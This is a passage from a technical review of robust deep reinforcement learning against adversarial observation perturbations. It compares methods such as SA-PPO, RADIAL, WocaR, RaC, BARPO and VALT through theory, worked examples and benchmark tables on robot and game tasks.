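In most tasks the bound is too loose to be of much use. With γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so the gap can't exceed 200 R_max. The bound improves on this only if the average distance is below 0.01. To stay below that, a false reading can shift the mean by only about a fortieth of the standard deviation for a policy that draws a single action from a normal distribution. Researchers also usually test policies with the randomness switched off, so they always take their mean action.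 Any shift in the mean then gives a distance of 1, which makes the bound useless. The theorem is a reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee how the resulting policy will perform.

### From the bound to a training loss

Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The two satisfy

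$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}}$$

Their version of PPO draws actions from a normal distribution whose mean μ(s) depends on the observation and whose covariance Σ does not. The KL divergence then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{y\in B(s)}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(s)\big)$$

The sum runs over states from recent episodes. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.003 and 1, which are far from the theorem's constant.

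A gradient search for the maximum over y never moves if it starts at y = s, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. One remedy is to add random noise to the gradient steps. Another is to compute a guaranteed upper limit on how much the network's output can change, and to minimise that limit.

The simplest way to get such a limit is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. If two inputs can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ can vary by at most 0.5 in either direction. These limits always hold but can be loose. For example, x and −x always add to zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows their sum to vary by 0.2. A penalty based on loose limits counts changes that no real reading could cause. Zhang and colleagues use tighter limits that account for some of these links between units.

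A deep Q-network has no action probabilities to compare, because it always takes the action with the highest value. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise it unless the best action for s has a higher value than every other action, by a set margin, for every reading in B(s). If the certified limits show that the best action never changes, the attack cannot affect the game. Zhang and colleagues could certify this for every frame in Pong, but for only about half of the frames in RoadRunner.

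*RobustVLA* (2025), a method for robot models that take in images and written instructions, avoids the search by penalising the squared gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the observation, up to a cap. When errors are small, random and equally likely in every direction, the average KL divergence is proportional to the average of this squared gradient, so the two penalties have much the same effect.

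### When the best action changes sharply

A penalty on sensitivity reduces nominal return if the best policy is sensitive. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 metre of the centre line, and its steering can take any value from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The best action is full left when the vehicle is right of centre and full right when it is left of centre. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen action and the best one. The sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres.

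A policy can switch gradually, with steering that changes linearly with position within a distance w of the centre. The penalty is the largest squared change in steering that a sensor error can cause at each position, averaged over all positions. The table gives the value of w that minimises the nominal cost plus λ times the penalty. For the noisy cost, all sensor errors up to 0.1 metres are equally likely.

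| λ | Width w | Nominal cost | Noisy cost | Worst-case cost | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.158 |
| 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| 19.7 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.380 | 0.113 |

The lowest possible nominal cost is zero, so the third column is also the nominal loss. This loss grows with λ because the smoother policy steers too gently near the centre. Of all such policies, the one at λ = 0.2 has the lowest cost under random noise, and the one at λ = 1 has the lowest worst-case cost. Above λ = 1, all three costs rise while the gap keeps shrinking, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would keep increasing the penalty.

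### When smoothing raises the return

The opposite happens when the best policy is smooth but training produces a jagged one. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a task in which the best action equals the distance to a target. Standard algorithms learned a policy close to an on–off switch, which made the control signal oscillate. With smoothness penalties, the policy came much closer to the ideal straight line.

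Zhang and colleagues found higher clean returns with their penalty in several tasks and lower ones in others. The table shows the version with certified limits. DDPG is a continuous-control algorithm that learns a deterministic policy.

| Task | Algorithm | Ordinary, clean | Penalised, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Penalised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 6,401 | 884 | 4,690 |
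| Walker2d | DDPG | 1,870 | 4,540 | 790 | 1,986 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 | 2,254 | 142 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 | 3,128 | 606 | 1,202 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,308 | 1,235 | 56 | 1,232 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that Humanoid, with 376 state dimensions, is hard to train. A network that sees only a small fraction of the possible states must generalize to the rest, and the penalty encourages similar actions in similar states, which can make learning steadier. But the largest gain, for DDPG on Walker2d, started from a weak baseline. The penalty only brought DDPG up to about the level of ordinary PPO, a better algorithm that scored 4,620 on the same task without a penalty.

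Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, has two penalties. One increases with the difference between actions at consecutive time steps, and the other with the difference between the action for a state and the action for a randomly disturbed copy of that state. These random disturbances are closer to sensor noise than those found by a worst-case search. In tests with four algorithms, CAPS reduced the average return on a simulated pendulum for three of them and raised it on Ant for all four, although returns on Ant varied widely between runs.

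On a real drone, CAPS cut the average current from 22.9 to 4.9 amperes compared with an earlier neural controller, but raised the tracking error from 5.2 to 9.3 degrees per second. With only the penalty on disturbed states, the error was 14.9. The smoother CAPS controller put far less strain on the motors, a benefit that the tracking error doesn't measure.

### RADIAL

A plain sensitivity penalty treats all changes of action alike, even when the new action is just as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which accounts for the consequences of a change by combining the ordinary loss with the same loss under pessimistic action probabilities.

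For PPO, the calculation uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive for actions better than the policy's average. Certified limits give the lowest and highest probability that each action could have over all readings in B(s). RADIAL uses the lowest probability for actions with a positive advantage and the highest for the others, which gives an upper limit on the loss under any permitted disturbance. For a Q-network, RADIAL penalises overlap between the certified value ranges of two actions, weighted by the difference between their values.

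The Q-network version also avoids a flaw that Oikarinen and colleagues found in Zhang and colleagues' penalty. That penalty requires a fixed margin between the value of the best action and the values of the others, even if the true values are almost equal, so the network has to distort its estimates. On Freeway, RADIAL scored 33.2 on clean observations, compared with 30.0 for the fixed-margin penalty. Some of the nominal loss there apparently came from the form of the penalty.

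RADIAL's margin is half the difference in value between the two actions. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised it to three quarters of the difference, the clean score in RoadRunner fell from 44,495 to 4,870. The policy also scored 4,870 under every attack, so it had no measured gap between clean and attacked scores, but very little return. They think the stricter requirement made training collapse into a simple policy.

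Whether the penalty improves the score depends on the size of the disturbance. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO scored 5,566 on clean observations and RADIAL scored 4,724. Under an attack half the size used in training, PPO still scored higher, at 5,179 to 4,480. At the full size, PPO fell to 1,484 and RADIAL only to 4,009.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on games with automatically generated levels. After training on 200 levels of CoinRun, RADIAL scored 7.1 on those levels and ordinary PPO scored 8.3. Both scored 6.7 on unseen levels. Fruitbot showed the same pattern, so in these two games RADIAL lost nominal performance only on the training levels. In Jumper, it scored lower than PPO on both training and unseen levels.

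The protection applies to the disturbances in B(s). *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) varied the brightness, contrast and rotation of game images and found that ordinary networks withstood these changes better than networks trained with RADIAL or Zhang and colleagues' penalty.

### WocaR

A policy that is insensitive to observation noise can still be unsafe. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are fine when observations are exact, but on the route near the bomb even a tiny change of action can be fatal. Penalising sensitivity makes the agent's actions change less, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the safer route.

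Their method, WocaR, adds a second value function that estimates the return under attack. If 𝒜(s′) is the set of actions that some reading in B(s′) could make the policy take, this function satisfies

$$Q_B^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}(s')}Q_B^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

Certified limits on the network's output give a set that contains 𝒜(s′), so the agent can learn Q_B from ordinary experience without training an attacker. WocaR then favours actions with a high value under both value functions. It also keeps a sensitivity penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the best and worst actions differ most in value.

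The next table shows Liang and colleagues' results. Each entry gives the returns with clean observations, with random noise and with the strongest attack. SA-PPO is PPO with Zhang and colleagues' penalty.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / 5,486 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,619 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 4,731 / 2,674 | 6,032 / 5,969 / 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,167 / 2,101 / 160 | 3,705 / 2,710 / 856 | 3,740 / 3,729 / 1,439 | 3,616 / 3,633 / 2,390 |
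| Walker2d | 4,472 / 3,007 / 804 | 4,487 / 4,465 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 5,184 / 1,395 | 4,156 / 4,244 / 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 / 5,261 / −2,580 | 4,292 / 4,986 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 5,031 / 1,544 | 5,596 / 5,558 / 3,164 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's return barely drops under random noise, but its noisy return is a third lower than PPO's. WocaR's clean return there is 15% lower than PPO's, but its noisy return is higher. On every robot, at least one penalised method has a higher noisy return than PPO.

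Differences in network architecture and training length make the clean returns hard to compare. Liang and colleagues describe WocaR's network as an LSTM and ordinary PPO's as fully connected, so memory may explain part of WocaR's lead. RADIAL trained for about twice as many steps as PPO. When Liang and colleagues limited it to the same number, its clean return on Walker2d was 2,143 instead of 5,251.

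### One family of bounds

In practice, RADIAL and WocaR both work better in combination with a sensitivity penalty. Andam and colleagues try to explain this by deriving a bound on the robustness gap for each method. Let d^π be the distribution of states that the policy visits on clean observations, π_B the policy acting on the worst readings, and D̄ the average total variation distance between π and π_B over d^π. The bound for RADIAL is

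$$G(\pi)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi_B}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^{\pi}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D$$

The first term, RADIAL's loss, adds up the immediate harm from acting on false readings in the states the policy normally visits. If it used the states the policy visits under attack, it would equal the gap exactly. The second term, a sensitivity penalty, accounts for the difference between the two sets of states. It limits how far an attack can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations.

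The bound for WocaR uses the advantage under attack, A_B:

$$G(\pi)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_B^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D$$

The first term of this inequality equals −G(π), by a standard identity that Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs. Moving that term to the left-hand side and dividing by two gives the corrected version of Theorem 5. The inequality is correct, but it adds no information about WocaR and doesn't show that WocaR's loss narrows the gap.

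Another of their theorems gives a better reason for combining WocaR's loss with the sensitivity penalty. It gives a lower bound on how much the worst-case return improves from one training update to the next. Choosing actions with a high advantage under attack raises this bound, while sensitivity to the observations and large policy changes lower it. WocaR's loss increases the advantage under attack, and the penalty keeps the sensitivity small.

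### The penalty weight as an exchange rate

In all these methods, the weight λ sets how much nominal return is worth losing to reduce the penalty by one unit. RADIAL sets the same trade-off by dividing the weight between its two losses, for example 80% on the ordinary loss and 20% on the pessimistic loss for Atari games. The best λ depends on the task. If all rewards double and the algorithm doesn't rescale them, the same λ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the return. Researchers usually try several values and keep the best.

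Andam and colleagues propose setting a limit on the gap instead. Their method, RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), maximises the nominal return while keeping an upper bound C(π) on the gap below a tolerance Δ. After each batch of experience it adjusts the weight, with a step size ρ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\big)$$

The weight rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once the policy meets it. The tolerance is a fraction η of the current return, such as 10%. RaC-SA takes its bound from the corrected Theorem 5, and RaC-Radial uses the new bound for RADIAL. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires that the worst-case return not fall between updates.

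The bounds are so loose that the limit is much stricter than it sounds. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 10% requires RaC-SA to keep the average distance below 0.0005. A policy that uses its sensors can hardly achieve this, so λ probably rises to the maximum that Andam and colleagues set. They chose that maximum by trying four values, so some manual tuning remains.

The study tested eight methods on three simulated robots, training each with the same small network for 2 million steps. It attacked every policy with 2,328 learned adversaries, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier studies. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return over three families of attack. "WocaR value term" is WocaR without its sensitivity penalty, and "SA" is the penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

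| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR value term | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
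| WocaR value term + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the sensitivity penalty to WocaR's value term reduced the clean return by 5% to 25% on all three robots and greatly improved the worst case. Adding it to RADIAL raised the clean return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but lowered it on Hopper.

RaC-SA's learned weight helped on two robots. Compared with a fixed weight, it raised the worst-case return by 1,006 points on HalfCheetah with no loss of clean return, and by 3,465 points on Walker2d with a 6% loss. On Hopper, it reduced the clean return by 36% and was no more robust.

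The tolerance did not predict the measured gap. The RaC-SA policy for HalfCheetah had a tolerance of 50% but lost only 4% of its return under attack, while the one for Walker2d had a tolerance of 10% and lost 33%. This may be partly because the limit applies to the discounted return of a randomised policy, whereas the tests measure total reward with the randomness switched off. An engineer who needs to cap the loss at 10% therefore still has to test the finished policy under attack.

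The table doesn't include ordinary PPO, so it can't show how much nominal performance any method loses relative to standard training. For each entry, Andam and colleagues also selected one agent from many, first for its clean return and then for its resistance to attack, so a typical training run could do worse on both.

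## Why does training against the worst case lose return in practice?

Sensitivity penalties raise the worst-case return only indirectly. Max–min training does so directly. During training, an adversary chooses the observations the policy receives to minimise its return, while the policy learns to maximise that return. Li and colleagues compared this with standard training and found that it reduced nominal return far more than most penalties do. They attribute the loss to the optimisation, because they hold that the standard and max–min objectives share the same best policy.

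### Standard and max–min training compared

Both methods build on PPO and train the same kind of small network on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method, tested all of them with random noise and three kinds of computed attack, and picked the median agent. They trained two attackers against only that agent, because training attackers takes a lot of computing time. An attack could shift each observed quantity by at most 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant.

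| Robot | Standard, clean | Standard, random noise | Standard, worst | Max–min, clean | Max–min, random noise | Max–min, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 2,101 | 2,058 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,815 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,648 |

Max–min training raised the worst-case return on all four robots but lowered the clean return, by amounts ranging from 32% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah. Under random noise of the same size, the standard policy's return was between 1.4 and 3.3 times that of the max–min policy.

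The result was even worse on Humanoid, a simulated person with 348 observed quantities. Standard training reached a clean return of 5,227 and max–min training only 551. Under the strongest of the four attacks tested, the standard policy scored 910 and the max–min policy 522. Max–min training therefore did worse even on worst-case return, which it was supposed to maximise.

### Where training stops

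Both methods change the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective fastest. They stop improving at what Li and colleagues call a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero and the objective does not curve upwards in any direction. This policy may be the best overall, or only the best among policies with similar weights.

They prove that max–min training approaches such a point. After K updates, the average squared gradient satisfies

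$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla J_B(\pi_k)\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{c_1\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+c_2\,\delta$$

Here σ measures the random error in the estimated gradient, δ measures how far the training adversary falls short of the strongest one, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the task and the network. The proof assumes that the gradients change smoothly and that the adversary's problem is locally strongly convex, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for neural networks. Standard training approaches its own stationary points at the same rate, so this theorem can't explain why max–min training ends at a lower return.

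They explain the lost return by the shapes of the two objectives. Imagine a landscape where each point is a policy and the height is its return. A policy's worst-case return is never above its nominal return, so adding an adversary can only lower the ground. It sinks much further under fragile policies than under robust ones. Standard training can climb through fragile policies to a high peak, but the adversary turns that route into a valley, and gradient-based training doesn't go down into a valley to reach a higher peak on the other side.

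### A two-state example

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small task that has two states, S1 and S2, and two actions, which we can call work and rest. In S1, working gives a reward of −0.45 and moves the agent to S2 with probability 0.3, while resting gives a reward of −0.1 and moves it there with probability 0.01. In S2, both actions give a reward of 0.5, but the agent stays there with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.01 if it rests. The discount factor is 0.9, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the adversary can make each state look like the other.

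| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Work only on reading S2 | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work only on reading S1 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Always working is the best policy with or without the adversary. Starting from a policy that always rests, standard training can reach it with the return rising throughout. The agent first learns to work in S2, which raises the return from −0.65 to 0.22, and then learns to work in S1 as well. But the intermediate policy depends on telling the two states apart. If the adversary swaps the readings, the agent works in S1 and rests in S2, which is the worst possible behaviour.

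The agent could avoid this danger by working equally often on both readings, so that the adversary has no effect. But as an agent that always rests starts to work more often in this way, its return first falls, from −0.65 to about −0.94 when it works 34% of the time, and gets back to −0.65 only when it works 63% of the time. Always resting is therefore a local optimum of the worst-case objective. In Li and colleagues' simulation, about a third of the starting policies ended up there.

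They also note that the robust policies, meaning those with no robustness gap, form two regions that touch at a single policy, which chooses to work 78% of the time whichever reading it gets. They take this as a sign that robust policies are poorly connected, which would make it hard for training to move between them. In this example, though, training gets stuck far below that policy, at always resting. The connecting policy isn't the obstacle, because the return rises on both sides of it as the agent works more.

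### BARPO

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a weaker adversary. Their method, bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO), replaces the most damaging reading with the one that changes the policy's action distribution most:

$$\nu(s)\in\arg\max_{y\in B(s)}D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y)\big)$$

The sensitivity penalty of Zhang and colleagues (SA) searches for the same false reading, then pushes the policy's action distributions on the true and false readings together. BARPO instead trains the policy to choose good actions on the false reading. The full BARPO method also adds the ordinary PPO loss, which Li and colleagues call guidance, and weights the adversarial loss by κ.

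The next table gives the clean return followed by the worst-case return. All of these policies use the same kind of network, without memory.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
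| Max–min with guidance | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO without guidance | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO has the highest worst-case return of the complete methods on every robot. Its clean return is above standard PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, but 4% below on HalfCheetah and 7% below on Ant. Under random noise, it beats standard PPO on every robot except Ant, where its return is 4,979 and standard PPO's is 5,329.

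Training with a penalty can also keep nearly all of the nominal return. SA loses 5% of it on HalfCheetah and less than 1% on Ant, and gains on the other two robots. Its worst-case return is higher than that of plain max–min training on every robot except Walker2d.

Guidance alone restores most of the clean return that max–min training loses, so much of that drop in the first comparison came from leaving the ordinary loss out of training. Changing the adversary improves worst-case return more than guidance does, especially on HalfCheetah, where BARPO without guidance reaches 3,337 and max–min training with guidance reaches only 1,086.

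The weaker adversary can help in the two-state example because it always shows the wrong state. The agent then faces an ordinary task with the labels swapped, and the uphill route is open again. But this adversary can also raise the return it is meant to lower. A policy that works only on reading S1 earns 0.22 against it but −2.09 on true readings. Li and colleagues prove that an attack found by gradient descent on the return does damage at least roughly proportional to the change it causes in the action distribution, when that change is small. They don't prove the converse, that whichever reading changes the action distribution most does damage.

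Guidance protects against this weakness because it also trains the policy on true readings. But it brings back the trap in the two-state example. If the ordinary return has weight 1 and the return against BARPO's adversary has weight κ, always resting is again a local optimum for any κ between about 0.14 and 7. The published results use κ values of 0.3 and 1, which are both in this range. The example shows how a trap can form, but it can't explain why BARPO with guidance does so well on the robots.

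### How much of the loss was avoidable?

The clearest evidence for an optimisation failure, which doesn't depend on the landscape theory, is that BARPO's policies have higher clean and worst-case returns than the max–min policies on all four robots. The max–min policies therefore did not trade nominal return for robustness, at least against these attacks. BARPO recovers all of the clean return that max–min training loses relative to standard PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, 94% of it on HalfCheetah and 90% on Ant.

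It is less certain that valleys caused the failure. Nobody can map the landscape of a large network directly, and two features of the training procedure could also explain the failure. First, the adversary in the theory has to choose a reading before the agent draws its action, but the training algorithm searches for the reading that makes PPO's objective worst for an action the agent has already drawn on a clean observation. This gives the adversary information that a real one couldn't have. Second, the search doesn't account for where a false reading would lead the agent later. BARPO's adversary doesn't use the drawn action, so the two methods differ in more than the adversary's strength.

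The attack size also grows during training, from zero to its full value after three quarters of the updates, so a policy has time to improve before the valleys reach their full depth. A more direct test would continue max–min training from a finished BARPO policy. If the policy stayed where it was, the earlier problem would be that training failed to reach such a policy. If its return fell, the cause would be the training objective itself.

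CAR-PPO, an earlier method from the same group as BARPO, trains on the most damaging nearby reading for each recorded action, yet its published clean and worst-case returns are higher than BARPO's on all four robots. A strong training adversary therefore doesn't always trap the policy, although CAR-PPO needed careful tuning.

BARPO's lead over other methods is also less secure than it appears in the table. Liang and colleagues published worst-case returns for WocaR that are higher than BARPO's on every robot, though only slightly on Walker2d. Li and colleagues retrained WocaR without the memory that Liang and colleagues describe and reported the median agent's results, which may explain why their figures for WocaR are lower. They also tuned the methods differently, choosing κ for BARPO from three values and, on Ant, the penalty weight for SA, RADIAL and WocaR from five.

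The claim that standard and max–min training share a best policy comes from the ISA-MDP, which excludes any false reading that would change the best action. The two-state example satisfies this condition because working is best in both states, so the agent doesn't need its sensor at all. The attacks on the robots don't respect it, so some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable. BARPO's own results still show a trade-off as the weight on the adversarial loss grows (clean return, then worst-case return):

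| Weight κ | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On Hopper, by contrast, the middle weight gave the best result on both measures.

### Putting a price on the adversary's choices

Training against a learned adversary also takes more simulator steps. ATLA runs the simulator separately for the policy and the adversary, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Virtual alternative training (VALT), the method in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoids the extra runs.

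It relies on the fact that the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. For a fixed policy, the adversary's best value function is therefore the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed, so a single function serves both. Because a false reading matters only through the action it leads to, the agent can work out the value of acting on reading y in state s without ever being shown y:

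$$q(y)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid y)\,Q(s,a)$$

This also lets the agent learn from stored experience. An adversary trained by ordinary reinforcement learning needs fresh runs with the current policy, which keeps changing.

VALT doesn't confine the adversary to the single worst reading. The adversary picks a distribution ν over readings and pays a price for departing from a reference distribution p, such as uniform noise over B(s). If the price is α times the KL divergence, and leaving aside a term for the randomness of the agent's actions, the value left to the agent is

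$$\min_{\nu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[q(y)]+\alpha\,D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{-q(y)/\alpha}\big]$$

Suppose two readings are equally likely under p and lead to values of 10 and 0. When the penalty α is very large, the adversary leaves the noise unchanged and the agent's value is 5, the average. With α = 5, the adversary shows the bad reading 88% of the time and the value is 2.8, including the penalty. As α approaches 0, the value approaches 0, the worst case. An engineer can therefore use α to set the training objective anywhere between the noisy return and the worst-case return. BARPO also weakens the adversary, but it has no setting that corresponds to a particular kind of sensor noise.

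### When training without noise works better

Training with a disturbance can hurt performance even when the disturbance is random and also present during testing. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on a noisy version of PacMan, Pong or Breakout and another on the original game, then tested both on the noisy version. In several of the 60 game variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher. The title refers to tennis, where a player might master the basic strokes faster indoors, away from the wind.

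No policy can score higher in the noisy game than that game's optimal policy. If an agent trained in the noisy game loses there to one trained elsewhere, it has failed to find that optimal policy, so the shortfall comes from learning and not from a conflict between objectives. Bono and colleagues found that the result depended on exploration. The agent trained in the noisy game won when the two agents had tried less similar combinations of state and action, and lost when their exploration was more alike.

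This noise affects the transitions, so the agents still see the true state. The agents are also much simpler than the robot controllers, since most of them store a separate value for every state and action. Gu and colleagues found that policies tend to handle observation noise better if they were trained with it, which is the opposite of the indoor-training effect. The effect is therefore a reason to include a policy trained without noise in any comparison, but it doesn't show that such a policy will usually perform best.

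### A broader benchmark

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested a much wider range of disturbances. Their main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms. It differs from the other two experiments in almost every respect:

| Study | Tasks | Disturbance | Training and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Four robots, plus Humanoid | False observations, shifted by up to 0.05 to 0.15 on the four robots | 2 million steps (10 million on Ant); 17 agents per method; weights chosen from a few values |
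| Bono and colleagues | 60 variants of three video games | Noise in the transition probabilities, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5 before rescaling | 1,000 episodes; 500 agents; settings from earlier work |
| Chen and colleagues | Locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control | 220 disturbances of several kinds, grouped into four levels of severity | Each algorithm's usual procedure and budget; five training runs |

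Chen and colleagues scored all tasks on a common scale where 0 and 100 represent fixed reference returns. On average, the robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level of disturbance and by 5.1 points at the most severe. If robust training mainly traded performance in easy conditions for performance in hard ones, the lead should have grown with the disturbance.

That average is only loosely related to nominal loss, because even the mildest level includes some disturbance. It also combines changes to observations, actions and dynamics, and some of the robust algorithms are built on stronger standard algorithms than others. For example, domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, did best against changed dynamics when combined with SAC.

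A version of ATLA with memory and a sensitivity penalty performed best under disturbed observations among the benchmark's algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment. This agrees with the earlier results on Ant, where the same combination kept most of the clean return. Training with an adversary can therefore work well when combined with such additions, though the benchmark doesn't include BARPO, RADIAL or WocaR, so it can't show how they compare with this version of ATLA.

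The same ATLA policy also did best under disturbed actions. But when Chen and colleagues combined changes in dynamics, delays and other disturbances, its score fell below half its nominal value on both tasks they tried, Hopper and a robot arm that pushes an object to a target.

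## Can a different objective limit the loss?

Training against the worst case gives no weight to nominal return. The max–min objective ranks a controller with a worst-case return of 4.01 above one with 4.00, even if the second earns twice as much on clean readings. An engineer who cares about both returns has to change the objective.

### The frontier between nominal and worst-case return

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed computing every sensible compromise and letting the user choose. They describe each policy by its nominal return and its worst-case return. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy improves one of these without lowering the other, and the Pareto-efficient policies form the frontier. To find them, Xu and Mannor maximise a weighted sum:

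$$w\,J(\pi)+(1-w)\,J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)$$

When only the rewards are uncertain, every Pareto-efficient policy maximises this sum for some weight w from 0 to 1. Conversely, every policy that maximises it for a weight strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto efficient.

In the one-step task with two states and a safe action, acting on the reading with probability q gave a nominal return of 4 + 6q and a worst-case return of 4 − 14q. The frontier is therefore a straight line from the safe policy (4 and 4) to the policy that always trusts its sensor (10 and −10). With weight w on the nominal return and 1 − w on the worst-case return, the weighted sum is 4 + (20w − 14)q. It is best to always take the safe action when w is below 0.7 and to always trust the sensor when w is above 0.7. In this task, the weighted sum equals the policy's expected return when the sensor swaps the readings with probability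 1 − w.

Xu and Mannor study uncertainty in the model, not in the observations. Suppose the transition probabilities are known but the rewards may lie anywhere in a set 𝓡, which limits the rewards of each state separately by linear inequalities. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, r̄ the nominal rewards and μ₀ the distribution of starting states. The problem becomes

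$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\; w\sum_{s,a}\bar r(s,a)\,x(s,a)+(1-w)\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a)=\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\;\;\text{for every } s'$$

The constraint requires visits to each state to equal arrivals in it. Linear programming duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single linear programme. The weight w appears only in the objective, so the set of allowed solutions does not change with w. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem for w = 0 and move from corner to corner of that set as w rises to 1, tracing the whole frontier in one pass. The running time can grow exponentially in theory, but the method works well in practice.

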